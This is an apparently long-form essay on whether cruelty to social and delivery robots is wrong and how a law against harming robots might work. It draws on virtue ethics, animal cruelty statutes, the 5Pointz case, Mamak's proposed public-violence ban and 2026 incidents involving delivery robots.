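It is possible but unproven that cruelty to robots makes people crueller to each other. Researchers could not ethically give participants weapons and wait to see whether they attacked anyone, as Flattery notes about games, but they should be able to measure milder behaviour. For example, volunteers could live with a robot for two months, some of them instructed to insult and hit it, and researchers could then see how patiently each volunteer dealt with a slow or clumsy stranger. They would have to stop the experiment if the volunteers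 began to behave badly at home.

### Could robots be a harmless outlet?

Robot abuse might also make people less cruel to each other. Sweeney suggests that people could vent their aggression on a robot, or use one to understand it, without hurting anybody. She compares this with boxing and rugby, in which societies allow and even admire violence between people who have agreed to it. Some people might also just find robot abuse funny. Children who play a skateboarding game often crash the skateboarder on purpose, and she thinks this may show a love of slapstick more than of suffering.

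She offers little evidence that attacking robots would reduce violence, and says only that the idea is "not inconceivable". The comparison with sport is also weak, because a boxer has an opponent who hits back, a referee and rules about when to stop, while a man alone with a robot has none of these. Cappuccio and colleagues allow for something closer to sport, a supervised programme in which a violent person uses robots as part of his therapy. They would judge him very differently from someone who collected the same robots to torture them for pleasure.

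Sweeney also doubts that robots could train people to hurt each other. She imagines a student of self-defence who has practised only on a robot. The student's first fight with a human will feel completely different because of the human's soft skin, sweat and warmth. Better engineering could remove this difference, but she thinks an emotional one would remain, because the student knows that a human can be hurt. Her example doesn't rule out such training, though. The student might still have learned where to strike, and the people most likely to use this knowledge are those least affected by the emotional difference.

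Sparrow points out that anyone who defends robots as an outlet for cruelty is also claiming that robots can change how people behave. Roboticists who build machines to teach children make the same claim, so it would be odd for them to insist that children can learn from a robot's lessons but not from hitting it. However, teaching robots are designed so that their lessons carry over to other situations, and abusing a robot may make most adults neither more nor less cruel in the long term.

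### What cruelty to a robot reveals

The expressive claim does not depend on any of this evidence. *Kate Darling on robot ethics* (Zuckerman, 2013) reports that a woman told Darling she would have no problem torturing a robot and asked whether this made her a bad person, and that Darling answered yes. Darling could give that answer without predicting that the woman would ever hurt anyone.

Sparrow defends this kind of judgement with three examples. In the first, a man becomes increasingly enraged as he beats a realistic robot dog, which cowers and cries until he "kills" it with a baseball bat. In the second, a man owns two robot butlers, one white and one black. He is always polite to the white one but swears at the black one and beats it. In the third, your former partner builds a robot that looks like you, then sexually assaults it. Most people would condemn all three men even if they owned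 the robots and never hurt a person.

The second and third examples are the most persuasive, but this may be because they involve contempt for real people. The owner of the butlers expresses contempt for black people, and the former partner expresses contempt for you, and their behaviour seems wrong largely for that reason. Only the dog example is about cruelty to robots as such, and it is also the one people are most likely to disagree about.

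Sparrow explains all three through virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that judges actions by the character they express. Cruelty shows in a person's feelings and fantasies as well as in their actions. If a man enjoys torturing a robot because it seems to suffer, his enjoyment is a sign of cruelty, whatever he does next. By this standard, the motive matters more than the damage. An engineer who kicks a robot to test its balance is not being cruel, and neither is someone who laughs because a robot has fallen over in a silly way.

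Sparrow then noticed that he would condemn a woman for beating her robot dog, but felt no inclination to praise her for patting it every day, taking it for walks and speaking to it gently. This is puzzling because, if cruelty to a robot is real cruelty, we would expect kindness to a robot to be real kindness.

His first explanation is that we judge failed attempts at good and evil differently. An incompetent attempt at murder is nearly as bad as murder, but a hopeless attempt to help someone is not nearly as good as helping. A robot can neither suffer nor benefit, so cruelty and kindness to it must both fail, and the cruelty counts for more. This comparison does not apply to anyone who knows that the robot cannot suffer. A would-be murderer believes that his victim can die, whereas a man who stabs what he knows to be a shop dummy has not attempted murder.

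The second explanation is better. Aristotle thought that every virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes knowing how the world works and what is actually good for others. A wise person knows that a robot gains nothing from a pat on the head, so patting it cannot be an act of kindness. Vice does not require this wisdom, so a person can be cruel while confused about what he is doing. Sparrow allows two exceptions. Someone who winces when a robot dog is kicked may be showing genuine concern for dogs, and someone who could not reasonably have known that the dog was a robot may be truly kind to it.

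Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, rejects the asymmetry. One of his arguments is that vice needs practical wisdom too, since a person who wants to harm a robot has to know where it is vulnerable. This seems to confuse practical wisdom with knowing how to cause harm, which a torturer can know without being wise in Aristotle's sense.

Sparrow believed that many people shared his reactions, but his only evidence was the responses of conference audiences. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this on 146 US adults. Each participant read four short stories about people's behaviour towards robots, all at the same level on a ten-level scale from least to most morally acceptable. Participants rated the person's virtue and the permissibility of the act from 1 to 10. Wang and colleagues found that people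 praised kindness to robots as much as they condemned cruelty.

They based this mainly on the shape of a curve relating the two sets of ratings. The best fit was a cubic curve, which they counted as symmetrical. That is a poor test, because every cubic curve is symmetrical about some point, which need not be the point between praise and blame. The permissibility ratings were also unreliable, because answers to the three questions behind them were so inconsistent that their reliability score was 0.288, when researchers usually want at least 0.7.

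A simpler comparison of the virtue ratings still supports their conclusion. People in the least acceptable stories received an average virtue rating of about 3.1, and those in the most acceptable stories about 7.9, both 2.4 points from the middle of the scale. Sparrow can no longer assume that most people share his intuition, though he could reply that he was describing how we should judge, and that people who admire kindness to robots are mistaken.

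### The obedient servant

Cappuccio and colleagues combine the expressive and causal claims, holding that abusing a robot both reveals a defect in someone's character and makes it worse. They call social robots "moral patients", but in a weaker sense than usual, because they think mistreatment is bad for the person who commits it and not for the robot.

Cappuccio and colleagues also try to explain why this should apply to robots and not to cars or power tools. A social robot seems to recognise its user by turning towards her, responding to her moods and treating her as important, and people partly build their sense of who they are from this kind of recognition. The robot also obeys every order and never complains. Cappuccio and colleagues fear that someone who gets used to such a servant will come to feel entitled to the same obedience from people. In some respects a robot could be more corrupting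 than a human slave, because a slave's owner might feel some guilt.

If they are right, most of the danger comes from ordinary use. A child who politely orders a robot about all day would be at risk even if nobody ever hit it, and a ban on robot abuse would not protect her. A company could reduce the risk by making its robots less humanlike, but Cappuccio and colleagues think this would make them less useful as companions for children or the elderly. The company could also encourage owners to respect their robots, but some might then become too attached to replace them.

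They think the same act can have different meanings. A worker who dismantles old robots, or kicks new ones to test their stability, does nothing wrong by learning to see them as machines. But they recommend that parents who can no longer afford to maintain their daughter's robot dog let her say goodbye to it, perhaps with a funeral, because forcing her to suppress her affection might damage her ability to feel it for others.

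### The comparison with Milgram

Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, accept that mistreating robots may damage the people who do it, but deny that this gives robots any rights. They compare robot abusers with the participants in Milgram's obedience experiments, whose victim was an actor. One participant later checked the death notices because he feared he had killed the man, and another was shaking so badly afterwards that he was not sure he could drive home.

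Their comparison likens the robot to the actor in Milgram's experiment, who only pretended to receive electric shocks. Someone who treats a robot as a slave may come to see himself as a slave owner, and a society in which many people did this might have good reason to discourage it. But the robot suffers no injustice, just as the actor received no shocks, so the only possible victims are the abuser and the people around him.

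The comparison with Milgram's experiments works well against the idea that the robot is wronged. It is less useful as evidence that the abuser is harmed, because Milgram's participants suffered from believing that they had hurt a real person, and a man who knows that his robot is a machine has no such belief. Anyone who argues that he is harmed too has to rely on Flattery's claim that our reactions do not follow our beliefs.

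Darling could accept almost everything Birhane and van Dijk say here, since her Kantian argument also protects robots for the sake of people. Gunkel objects that this makes robots mere instruments of human welfare. Flattery answers that Gunkel assumes, contrary to the argument, that robots are moral patients. If they are not, using them as instruments is not wrong.

### From bad character to law

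The expressive claim is more secure than the causal one, but it is a weaker basis for legislation. When Darling presented her ideas in 2013, Tim Davies of Harvard's Berkman Center observed that she was arguing from people's character, whereas law generally deals with the consequences of what they do. Sweeney similarly argues that a parent who taught a child to destroy all her teddy bears in a series of sacrificial ceremonies would be a bad parent but would not be committing a crime. Cappuccio and colleagues also prefer good examples, codes of conduct and better design to prohibitions, at least for what adults do in private.

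A lawmaker who wanted to punish such an adult would have to assume that cruelty to robots makes people crueller to each other, which at present is a guess. Acting on that guess might be reasonable if the law burdened people very little. The philosopher Susan Anderson goes further, arguing that we should require respectful treatment of robots if there is "any chance" that mistreating them would affect how people treat each other. Taken literally, her rule would also require a ban on violent games and probably on alcohol.

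Flattery thinks that such caution should begin before anyone builds the robots. A law against abusing sentient-like robots would protect the machines that created the risk to humans, and making fewer of them would be safer. Flattery therefore proposes that designers minimise the appearance of sentience unless they have a good reason not to, such as a robot's usefulness in healthcare. A transparent panel showing a robot's circuits would not be enough, because people might still react to its cries. The rule would still allow the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that barely resembles an animal, though some owners treat it as a pet.

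## How would a law against harming robots work?

Flattery's rule for designers would do nothing about robots people already own. To stop people from abusing those robots, a legislature would need a protective regime, a set of legal rules that forbids or limits harm to a class of things whether or not they hold rights. Legislatures have made such rules for animals, murals, shrines and flags, and some of these rules apply even to owners.

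### Animals, and Darling's proposal

Early laws against cruelty to animals were partly about property. An 1829 New York statute made it an offence to maliciously kill someone else's horse, cow or sheep, which protected the owner's investment. But it forbade even the owner to torture the animal, so it must have had another purpose too. Germany's criminal code of 1871 punished people who tormented animals in public or in a way that caused offence. A farmer who beat his ox unseen in his own barn usually broke no law, because the code mainly protected people from the sight of cruelty.

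*The Almost People* (Ozturk, 2022) describes the German law that came next, a 1933 act passed under the Nazis that protected animals regardless of how people felt about them. Its core provisions survive in the Animal Welfare Act of 1972, which calls animals "fellow creatures" and forbids causing them pain, suffering or harm without reasonable cause. Irish law forbids causing unnecessary suffering to animals that people keep or control, and Italian law punishes anyone who kills or injures an animal cruelly or unnecessarily.

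Ozturk argues that the law protects animals according to how much they look or behave like us, not how much they suffer. Apes get the most protection, other mammals somewhat less, and insects almost none. If Ozturk were right, protecting humanlike robots would be a natural next step. But the evidence of sentience is also generally strongest for the animals most like us, so concern for suffering could explain the same pattern. German law also protects octopuses and crabs, which look nothing like people, presumably because legislators were worried about what these animals feel.

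Darling's proposed law would be modelled on animal abuse statutes but would apply to social robots. The legal scholar Kamil Mamak (2022), in *Should violence against robots be banned?*, quotes her definition of a social robot, which requires a body, autonomy and social interaction and so would exclude factory arms and chatbots.

Kate Darling's reason for comparing robots with animals does not depend on robot abuse making people crueller. According to Smithsonian Magazine's account of her views, people bond with animals and see an attack on an animal as an attack on those who value it. In a passage quoted in Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013), she says the argument applies if society wants to protect animals because of these attachments, whatever the animals are capable of. That condition is only partly true. Attachment helps explain why it is so bad to hurt a family's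 dog, but the law also protects a stray that nobody loves. A robot law based on attachment alone would protect the Paro that a woman in a care home sleeps beside, but not an identical one in the storeroom.

A drafter could not simply replace "animal" with "robot" in a cruelty statute. The phrase "unnecessary suffering" distinguishes a vet who operates on a dog from a man who cuts one open for fun. A robot that feels nothing cannot suffer, so the statute would have to forbid treatment that would be cruel if the robot were an animal. Read literally, that rule would cover a technician who unscrews the leg of a robot that is switched on.

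### Murals, shrines and flags

In the United States, an artist can sometimes stop the owner of an artwork from destroying it. The Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 gives the artist who made a painting or sculpture the right to prevent its destruction if it has "recognized stature", and to prevent changes that would damage the artist's reputation. According to govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, the artist keeps this right after selling the work. She can waive it in a signed document but cannot transfer it, and for new works it lasts until she dies.

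The best-known case under the Act is *Castillo v. G&M Realty L.P.* (2020), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. The developer Gerald Wolkoff owned run-down warehouses in Long Island City, New York, and in 2002 he enlisted the spray-paint artist Jonathan Cohen to turn them into an exhibition space. The site, known as 5Pointz, attracted thousands of visitors a day. When Wolkoff decided to replace it with luxury apartments, the artists sued. In November 2013 the trial judge refused to block the demolition while the case continued. Wolkoff began destroying the art that night, and a few nights later his workmen whitewashed the walls.

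The judge found that 45 of the works had recognized stature and that Wolkoff had acted out of "pure pique and revenge". He awarded 21 artists the maximum of $150,000 for each work, or $6.75 million in total, according to Carron (2020), in *Case Review of the 5Pointz Appeal*. Because he could not put a reliable market value on the paintings, he awarded a fixed sum for each work, as the Act allowed, rather than compensation for a proven financial loss. The appeals court upheld the whole amount.

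5Pointz is a useful precedent for anyone who wants to limit what owners may do to their robots. But the right belonged to the artists, and visitors who loved the murals could not have sued. A similar law for robots would protect their designers. The existing Act would not protect most robot designers, because companies make robots like Pepper by the thousand. It covers only works that exist in a single copy or in a signed, numbered edition of 200 or fewer, according to the definition in PolicyRisk's *Title 17—Copyrights*.

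The Act's rule on notice might be more helpful. If a work can be removed from a building undamaged, the owner must normally try to notify the artist and give her 90 days to remove it or pay for its removal. A legislature could similarly require a care home to offer a Paro to the resident who has named it before throwing it away. That resident would miss the seal more than anyone, but property law gives her no claim to it if the home owns it.

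Laws on cultural heritage protect the attachments of whole communities. In 2012, armed groups occupying Timbuktu, in Mali, destroyed or badly damaged ten religious and historic buildings, mostly the mausoleums of Muslim saints. Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi, who headed the groups' morality brigade, directed the attacks. The International Criminal Court sentenced him to nine years in prison after he admitted a war crime, according to its case page, *The Prosecutor v. Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi*.

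The International Criminal Court (2016) held that crimes against property are generally less grave than crimes against people. But when it assessed Al Mahdi's crime of overseeing the destruction of buildings in Timbuktu, it took into account their symbolic and emotional value to the inhabitants, who had maintained them together. The court also made him liable for €2.7 million in reparations to the community, according to JURIST's *ICC reduces sentence of Mali jihadist convicted of overseeing destruction of Timbuktu* (2021).

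The mausoleums in Timbuktu could be protected because they mattered to people, without any claim that they felt pain. A robot may occasionally matter to many people in a similar way. Vandals in the United States destroyed hitchBOT, a robot that had hitchhiked through several countries, and Mamak cites an analysis of tweets in which people regarded the vandals as morally corrupt. But the people of Timbuktu cared about those particular buildings, whereas one new Pepper robot is much like another. Nine of the ten buildings were also UNESCO World Heritage sites, so they were on a public list of protected sites. A legislature could list a few famous robots, but this would not protect the rest.

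American courts have refused to protect the US flag from being burned, though many people revere it. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Constitution protects flag burning as political expression (Superville, 2025, *Trump moves to ban flag burning despite Supreme Court ruling that Constitution*). Justice William Brennan wrote that the government may not ban the expression of an idea "simply because society finds the idea itself offensive or disagreeable". Congress then passed a national ban, which the Court struck down in 1990 (WBHM, *Flag burning has a long history in the U.S.*).

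In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to investigate and prosecute people who burn the flag. Jay Carey, an Army veteran, burned one near the White House the same day. Prosecutors charged him with lighting a fire in the wrong place and lighting one that damaged property, but not with burning a flag. In March 2026 they moved to drop the case, according to the Associated Press' *Feds move to dismiss charges against Army veteran who burned American flag* (2026).

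An American ban on kicking robots would be safest from a free-speech challenge if it applied regardless of the message the kicker meant to send. Prosecutors might still lose if they used it against a warehouse worker who smashed his own robot at a demonstration against automation. Their case would be especially weak if the legislature had justified the ban by saying that onlookers find such behaviour offensive.

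### Mamak's ban on public violence

Mamak would ban violence against robots because it offends onlookers, although he has Polish law in mind. Poland punishes people for indecent acts and swearing in public, and for drinking alcohol outside permitted places. They may do all these things at home, because the purpose is to spare other people an unpleasant sight. Mamak thinks violence against robots should be treated the same way. People dislike seeing it even when they know the robot feels nothing, so explaining how robots work would not solve the problem.

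Mamak's rule would read roughly, "Whoever publicly treats life-like robots violently shall be subject to punishment." A robot is life-like if it looks like a human or an animal. One that looks like a stone or a loaf of bread would get no protection, however sophisticated it was. He prefers this test to Darling's category of social robots because a passer-by can see what a robot looks like but often cannot tell whether it has a social role. The rule would cover only intentional violence against physical robots in physical public places.

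Under Mamak's proposal, the penalty would be a reprimand or a fine, with no criminal record and no prison. Poland's existing fine for indecent acts goes up to 1,500 złoty, or about €350. That provision also allows detention, so simply adding robots to it would go further than Mamak intends.

Mamak's proposal does not depend on robots being moral patients or on the unproven claim that robot abuse makes people crueller. But he still has to show that the public minds robot abuse enough to want a law against it, and many of the viewers surveyed by Yang and colleagues did not. He accepts that this needs more research.

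Mamak also expects the ban to have moral side effects. Robots would be safer in public, and people might gradually come to think that robots matter for their own sake. Laws can change moral opinion in this way, and he cites the legal recognition of rape within marriage as an example. The comparison is awkward, because a wife was always a moral patient and the law was correcting an injustice to her. If robots feel nothing, a law that persuaded people otherwise would spread a mistake. Mamak acknowledges that opponents of moral status for robots could treat this as a reason to reject his proposal.

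### What a drafter has to decide

A test based on appearance is easier to apply than one based on social function, but some cases would still be unclear. In 2019 a drunk man in California knocked over a K5, a security robot, and kicked it repeatedly. Mamak uses the case to introduce his argument, yet the K5 is roughly egg-shaped and moves on wheels, so a court might decide that it is not life-like. A delivery robot with LED eyes would also be hard to classify, because it is a box with a face. The test would also cover the spider robot that aroused the least anger in the study by Yang and colleagues. Manufacturers could settle the doubt by labelling the protected models, but they would then be deciding which of their own products got special protection.

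**Which acts to forbid.** Property law requires some damage, whereas Mamak's rule would also cover a kick that left no mark. Punishing people for insulting a robot would be excessive, so a ban should probably cover only physical violence. But such a ban would miss some of the acts that would hurt an owner most. Someone who has talked to the same companion robot for ten years might mind damage to its arm much less than the deletion of its memory, which isn't physical violence.

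The law would also have to specify the offender's state of mind. The Visual Artists Rights Act covers both intentional and grossly negligent destruction. Mamak's narrower rule fits robot abuse better, because a cyclist who carelessly hits a delivery robot has not been cruel to it. If the purpose is to protect onlookers, the law should also require that the offender knew somebody might see him. A legislature influenced by Sparrow might want to punish only people who enjoy a robot's apparent suffering. But enjoyment is hard to prove, and it would be strange for a court to investigate a man's feelings about his own machine.

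The most important choice is whether owners may destroy their own robots, because property law already forbids almost everyone else from doing so. A statute modelled on animal cruelty law would restrict owners everywhere, while Mamak's proposal would restrict them only in public. Laws on slaughter suggest a compromise, in which owners could scrap a robot if they switched it off first and did the work out of sight. This would add little to Mamak's rule, because switching off a robot that feels nothing spares only the people watching, and nobody would be watching.

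Any of these laws would need exceptions, starting with testing and repair. The Visual Artists Rights Act offers some suitable wording, since it does not treat changes due to conservation as destruction unless somebody was grossly negligent. Mamak would also exempt artistic violence, although his one-sentence draft does not mention it. Someone who kicked a robot in the street could then claim that it was performance art. In the 5Pointz case, the appeals court was wary of letting judges decide what art is worth and wanted them to rely mainly on experts, which would be expensive in a case over a small fine. An American law would also have to exempt some forms of protest.

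Hörnle, in *The Challenges of Human-Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, asks whether self-defence against a robot is possible, since self-defence traditionally means resisting an unlawful attack and a machine cannot break the law. German civil law has a rule that lets people damage a dangerous thing to protect themselves or others, provided the damage is not out of proportion to the danger. A robot statute could copy this rule, which would allow a pedestrian to knock over a humanoid about to fall on her child.

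Police and prosecutors would enforce a public decency law or a cruelty statute. If the law allowed private lawsuits instead, it would have to define who could sue. Allowing anyone who was upset to sue could produce thousands of claimants from a single video of a kicked robot. Allowing the manufacturer to sue would give it a say over what customers did with robots they had bought. The more sensible candidates are the owner and perhaps one person with a close, provable attachment to the robot, such as a care home resident who sleeps beside the home's robotic seal, Paro.

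The penalty should depend on what the law is for. A small fine is enough to discourage an unpleasant spectacle. A fixed sum, like the one in the Visual Artists Rights Act, suits the loss of a robot worth almost nothing to anyone but the person who loved it. Prison would be hard to justify for harm to something that probably feels nothing.

A law against harming robots might also lead to child-abuse investigations. In *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, Darling told Lalji that animal abuse in a home with children automatically triggers such an investigation in most states, and that the same link might hold for robots. A legislature would need evidence of that link before having a family investigated because a parent kicked a robotic toy.

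### One man and two robots

Suppose a man kicks apart his own humanoid robot in a park while children watch, then does the same to a stranger's robot. The table shows how five regimes would treat him.

| Regime | His own robot | The stranger's robot | Who brings the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary property law | No offence | Criminal damage and compensation | Prosecutor; the stranger for compensation |
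| Public decency offence | Small fine | Small fine, as well as the property case | Police or prosecutor |
| Cruelty statute | Offence, even in private | Same offence, as well as the property case | Prosecutor |
| Aggravated damage offence | No offence | Criminal damage with a heavier sentence | Prosecutor |
| Right enforced by a guardian | Guardian sues the man | Guardian and stranger both sue | Guardian; the stranger for his own loss |

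Ordinary property law protects only the stranger's robot. The stranger can recover the cost of repairing or replacing it, which may be very little if the robot is old, even if his family adored it. The man may do what he likes to his own robot unless he breaks some general rule, for example by injuring a child with a flying part.

A public decency offence treats the two attacks alike, because the children saw much the same thing both times. Who owns the robot matters only in the separate property case. The man could avoid the fine by destroying his robot in his garage instead.

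The cruelty statute is the only one of the five that lets the state punish him for what he does in the garage, but it is also the hardest to justify there. Nobody is watching and his robot does not suffer, so the only justification left is that he will become crueller to people, and there is little evidence for that. The case for the statute would be much stronger if there were a serious chance that the robot could feel pain.

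Under an aggravated damage offence, a court would start from the damage to the stranger's property and increase the sentence if children were present or the robot meant a great deal to somebody. The judges in Al Mahdi's case reasoned in a similar way about the people of Timbuktu. Such an offence would be a modest change to existing law, and a legislature need not restrict it to robots. Smashing a disabled child's wheelchair in front of her is worse than smashing an empty shop's window, even if the repairs cost the same. But the offence would not apply to the man's own robot, since he has damaged nobody else's property.

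A right enforced by a guardian would give the robot a claim of its own, which many theorists would say makes it a legal person. Stone proposed a similar arrangement for trees. A forest's guardian can try to keep it healthy, but it is hard to know what a guardian should want for a robot that has no interests. The guardian might ask for repairs, a newer body or nothing at all, and none of these would be better for the robot than the others. If a court ordered the man to pay for repairs to his own robot, he would just be restoring his own property. If he had to pay both the stranger and the guardian for damage to the stranger's robot, he might pay twice for one repair.

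### Is a special law worth having?

Critics can object that a term like "life-like" is too vague for people to know in advance what is forbidden. Mamak could reply that courts already apply terms such as "indecent". But vague terms do cause trouble. In the 5Pointz case, an advisory jury found that 28 works had "recognized stature", while the judge found that 45 did. The jury recommended $651,750 in statutory damages, less than a tenth of what the judge awarded. Such uncertainty is tolerable if the worst penalty is a €350 fine, but much less so if it is a prison sentence.

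Mamak accepts that many scholars think there are already too many crimes, and that using law to enforce morality tends to create more. He answers that anyone who rejects a ban on robot violence for this reason should also reject the ban on public indecency. The comparison shows that his proposal is consistent with existing law, but a critic could equally conclude that some existing offences should be repealed. Legislatures also don't ban everything that is unpleasant to watch, and Mamak himself notes that spitting and screaming in public are mostly legal. He explains that violence against robots is a newer problem and may grow as robots become more lifelike, which is a good reason to discuss a ban early but a weaker reason to pass one.

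The objection from liberty to such a law is that the state should not punish someone who has harmed nobody. Ozturk discusses it through a dispute between two British lawyers, Patrick Devlin and H. L. A. Hart. Devlin thought that a shared morality holds society together, so society may defend it by law. Hart replied, in Ozturk's account, that the criminal law should enforce moral values only where there is a close threat of harm. Ozturk sides with Devlin and suggests penalties for robot abuse modelled on those for cruelty to animals.

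But Ozturk also accepts that immorality alone does not justify a criminal penalty, since most people think adultery is wrong, yet it is not a crime in Germany, Italy or Ireland. Robot abuse is supposed to be different because it affects the general peace and order of society. That may be true when a man kicks a humanoid apart in front of children, but it is hard to believe when he does it in his garage, so Devlin's argument supports Mamak's ban on public abuse better than a cruelty statute. Even in public, distress alone cannot justify a penalty, because many people hate watching boxing and it is legal to televise it.

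Mamak points out that destroying someone else's robot is already a crime. In a later book, *Robotics, AI and Criminal Law*, he considers whether the way people experience robots gives grounds, beyond property, for protecting them. A special law would add to property law in three situations: when owners attack their own robots, when an attack leaves no damage, and when the person who suffers most is not the owner.

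General public order laws can already deal with some of the first two. A man who loses his temper in front of frightened children may be guilty of disorderly conduct whether he kicks a robot, a bin or a bicycle. Where the police can already use such a law, the offence Mamak proposes would mainly make it clearer that robots are included.

Property law does much less for a woman whose care home throws away her Paro robot seal. A decency offence or a cruelty statute wouldn't help her either, because the home has done nothing violent and any fine would go to the state. She would gain more from 90 days' notice and the chance to keep the seal. A legislature could require both without mentioning robots, and the same rule could protect a resident who plays the home's old piano every afternoon.

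## What protection does the law give robots today?

No legislature appears to have passed anything like Mamak's proposed ban on public violence against robots. Today the law protects a robot roughly as it protects any other property. Tennessee authorities treated a 2022 attack on a robot as felony vandalism. Vandalism there becomes a felony when the damage exceeds $1,000, so an expensive robot gets more protection than a cheap one, however lifelike the cheap one is. Police in Philadelphia have warned that people who damage delivery robots could be charged with criminal mischief, Pennsylvania's term for damaging property, or with breaking the city code, according to Infobae's *Bloquear robots que hacen domicilios puede llevarte a la cárcel* (2026).

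In 2026, police in Hollister, California, investigated two attacks on robots as vandalism. The robots belonged to Daxbot and were surveying the city's pavements, partly to see how accessible they were. In one incident, a man on a bicycle stopped and knocked a robot over. In the other, a man hit one robot, then hit a second that was recording him, and poured out what police believed was beer (CBS News' *California pair accused of hitting, pouring beer on robots analyzing sidewalks*). Police arrested one man on suspicion of resisting arrest and another on suspicion of possessing a dagger, and only later identified them as suspects in the vandalism. The arrests are weak evidence that police pursue people who attack robots.

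### Attacks on delivery robots in 2026

Most people who attack delivery robots are probably never arrested. In recent attacks described by The Business Times, a crowd in Los Angeles surrounded a robot and pounded it, a man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge, and three men in Sacramento filmed themselves slamming one onto the pavement. Their video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI", received nearly 2.5 million views. Uber Eats introduced its robots in Philadelphia in March, and by 1 April people there had attacked two in about a fortnight, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026).

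Dan Ives, an analyst at an investment bank, says about 5,000 delivery robots work in the United States and expects 8,000 within three years. Nobody has good figures on how often people attack them. A spokesperson for the Philadelphia police said that officers learn of an attack only if someone reports it, and the companies often don't.

Serve Robotics, one of the main operators, does not call the police or try to identify an attacker unless the situation is dangerous. Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, said in Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026) that the robots are "built to handle being kicked over" and that cleaners remove graffiti at night "unless it looks cool". He said the problem affected less than 1% of 100,000 trips. A rival company, Coco, fits its robots with an alarm. Both companies say the attacks cost them too little to matter much to the business. Both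 also need the public to like their robots, so prosecuting attackers, such as drunk students, might harm the companies more than the attacks do.

Serve's policy shows that property law has little to do with the robot itself. Kicking a robot wrongs its owner, so the owner can in practice forgive the kick by staying silent. If the robot had its own claim against being kicked, it would be much harder to justify letting Serve decide that the kick did not matter.

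Harming or obstructing a robot does not seem to be a separate offence anywhere, even if the robot belongs to the police. US federal law makes it a crime to harm a police dog or horse, but someone who wrecked a police robot would apparently face the same kind of charge as someone who wrecked a patrol car. Some lawmakers are more worried about the misuse of robots. A 2026 Massachusetts bill would punish anyone who used a robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain another person, and would let the victims sue (Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*).

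### Robots as pedestrians

American states have passed many laws about delivery robots, mostly to let them onto the pavement. Pennsylvania's Act 106 of 2020 is one of the most permissive. According to Pittsburgh City Paper, it passed mainly with Republican support, while Democrats called it a job killer, and it became law without the governor's signature. Delivery companies such as Amazon and FedEx had promoted similar bills around the country.

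The Act changed the definition of "pedestrian" in the state's vehicle code. A pedestrian is now a person on foot, a person with a mobility-related disability who uses a wheelchair or similar device, or a personal delivery device. PennDOT's *Personal Delivery Devices and Making Editorial Changes* (2021), a bulletin from the state's transport department, explains that because the robot is not a vehicle, its owner does not have to register it as one.

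A delivery robot classed as a pedestrian may weigh up to 550 pounds (about 250 kg) unloaded, whereas Washington state set its limit at 120 pounds. The robot may travel at up to 12 miles per hour on the pavement, three or four times walking pace, and up to 25 on the road.

The Act imposes most of its duties on the company authorised to run the robots and on the employees who operate them. They must follow the rules for pedestrians and some additional ones. In a pedestrian area, they must "yield the right-of-way, or safely navigate around" all pedestrians and cyclists, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Because the Act counts robots as pedestrians, a literal reading would require two robots that met on a pavement to each yield to the other or steer around it, though the drafters presumably had only people in mind.

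A human must also supervise every robot. At first, an operator normally has to stay within 30 feet and keep the robot in sight. Once the company has shown it can run its robots safely, the operator may monitor them remotely but must be able to take control. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1199* (2020), the bill that became the Act, also requires companies to explain how a police officer can stop or disable a robot. A company that breaks the rules can be fined between $25 and $1,000.

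The duty to yield matters most to people who cannot step aside. Before the Act passed, Starship tested delivery robots at the University of Pittsburgh. A student who used a wheelchair reported that one had trapped her in the street by stopping at a curb cut, the ramp she needed to get onto the pavement. The university paused the tests, according to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*, but they later resumed. In Los Angeles in 2025, a man with cerebral palsy filmed a Serve robot that repeatedly swerved in front of his mobility scooter and braked, causing a collision (Harter, 2025, *A delivery robot's crash with a disabled man sparks controversy*).

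Act 106 includes the wheelchair user and the robot in the same definition, but it requires the robot's operator to give way to her. A fine of as little as $25 is a weak incentive to do so, and it would not help someone who was already stuck in traffic.

Cities can do little about such problems on their own. Act 106 lets a municipality ban robots from a particular street or pavement if it decides, after consulting the company, that they would be a hazard there, but otherwise the municipality can hardly regulate them. A cycling campaigner slightly overstated this when complaining to Pittsburgh City Paper that the act allowed "no local municipal input".

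Other states are still deciding how much control to leave to cities. Louisiana used to let local authorities prohibit delivery robots for public safety. Since 29 May 2026, local authorities may only regulate the robots, and only in ways consistent with state law, according to the official digest of Louisiana Legislature's *Act 437 (HB 606)* (2026). The act also treats a robot in operation like a pedestrian or cyclist, with some exceptions. Tennessee's 2026 law lets local governments ban the robots. DoorDash wants New Mexico to forbid most local rules on robots such as its 350-pound Dot, which can travel at 20 miles per hour. KANW's *Delivery company DoorDash wants to roll out robots on New Mexico roads* (2026) reports that a state senator called this part of the proposal a "huge red flag".

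### The arrest of Carolyn Marvin

The best-known dispute over these laws began in Philadelphia, where the company Avride runs delivery robots for Uber Eats. Sottile (2026) reported for CNN, in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, that Carolyn Marvin had regularly stood in front of the robots before October 14. Marvin, who once taught a course on freedom of expression at the University of Pennsylvania, would block a robot for 10 or 15 minutes when she had time, moving as it moved. She was protesting against the loss of delivery workers' jobs, the danger to people on the pavement and the cameras that the robots carry.

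Hunt (2026) reports that Marvin stopped in front of a robot in a busy part of the city, and a larger crowd than usual gathered. Some people supported her, while others thought she was being unfair to the customer waiting for lunch. Somebody called the police, who said they received a report of "criminal mischief involving a robot". Marvin ignored "multiple commands" to move and received a "criminal violation notice" for disorderly conduct.

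Officers handcuffed a woman who had impeded a robot and put her in the back of a squad car. She told CNN that she had never expected to be arrested, because "I wasn't impeding any persons. I was impeding a machine" (HeadTopics' *The Arrested Woman Who Won't Let The Robots Pass*).

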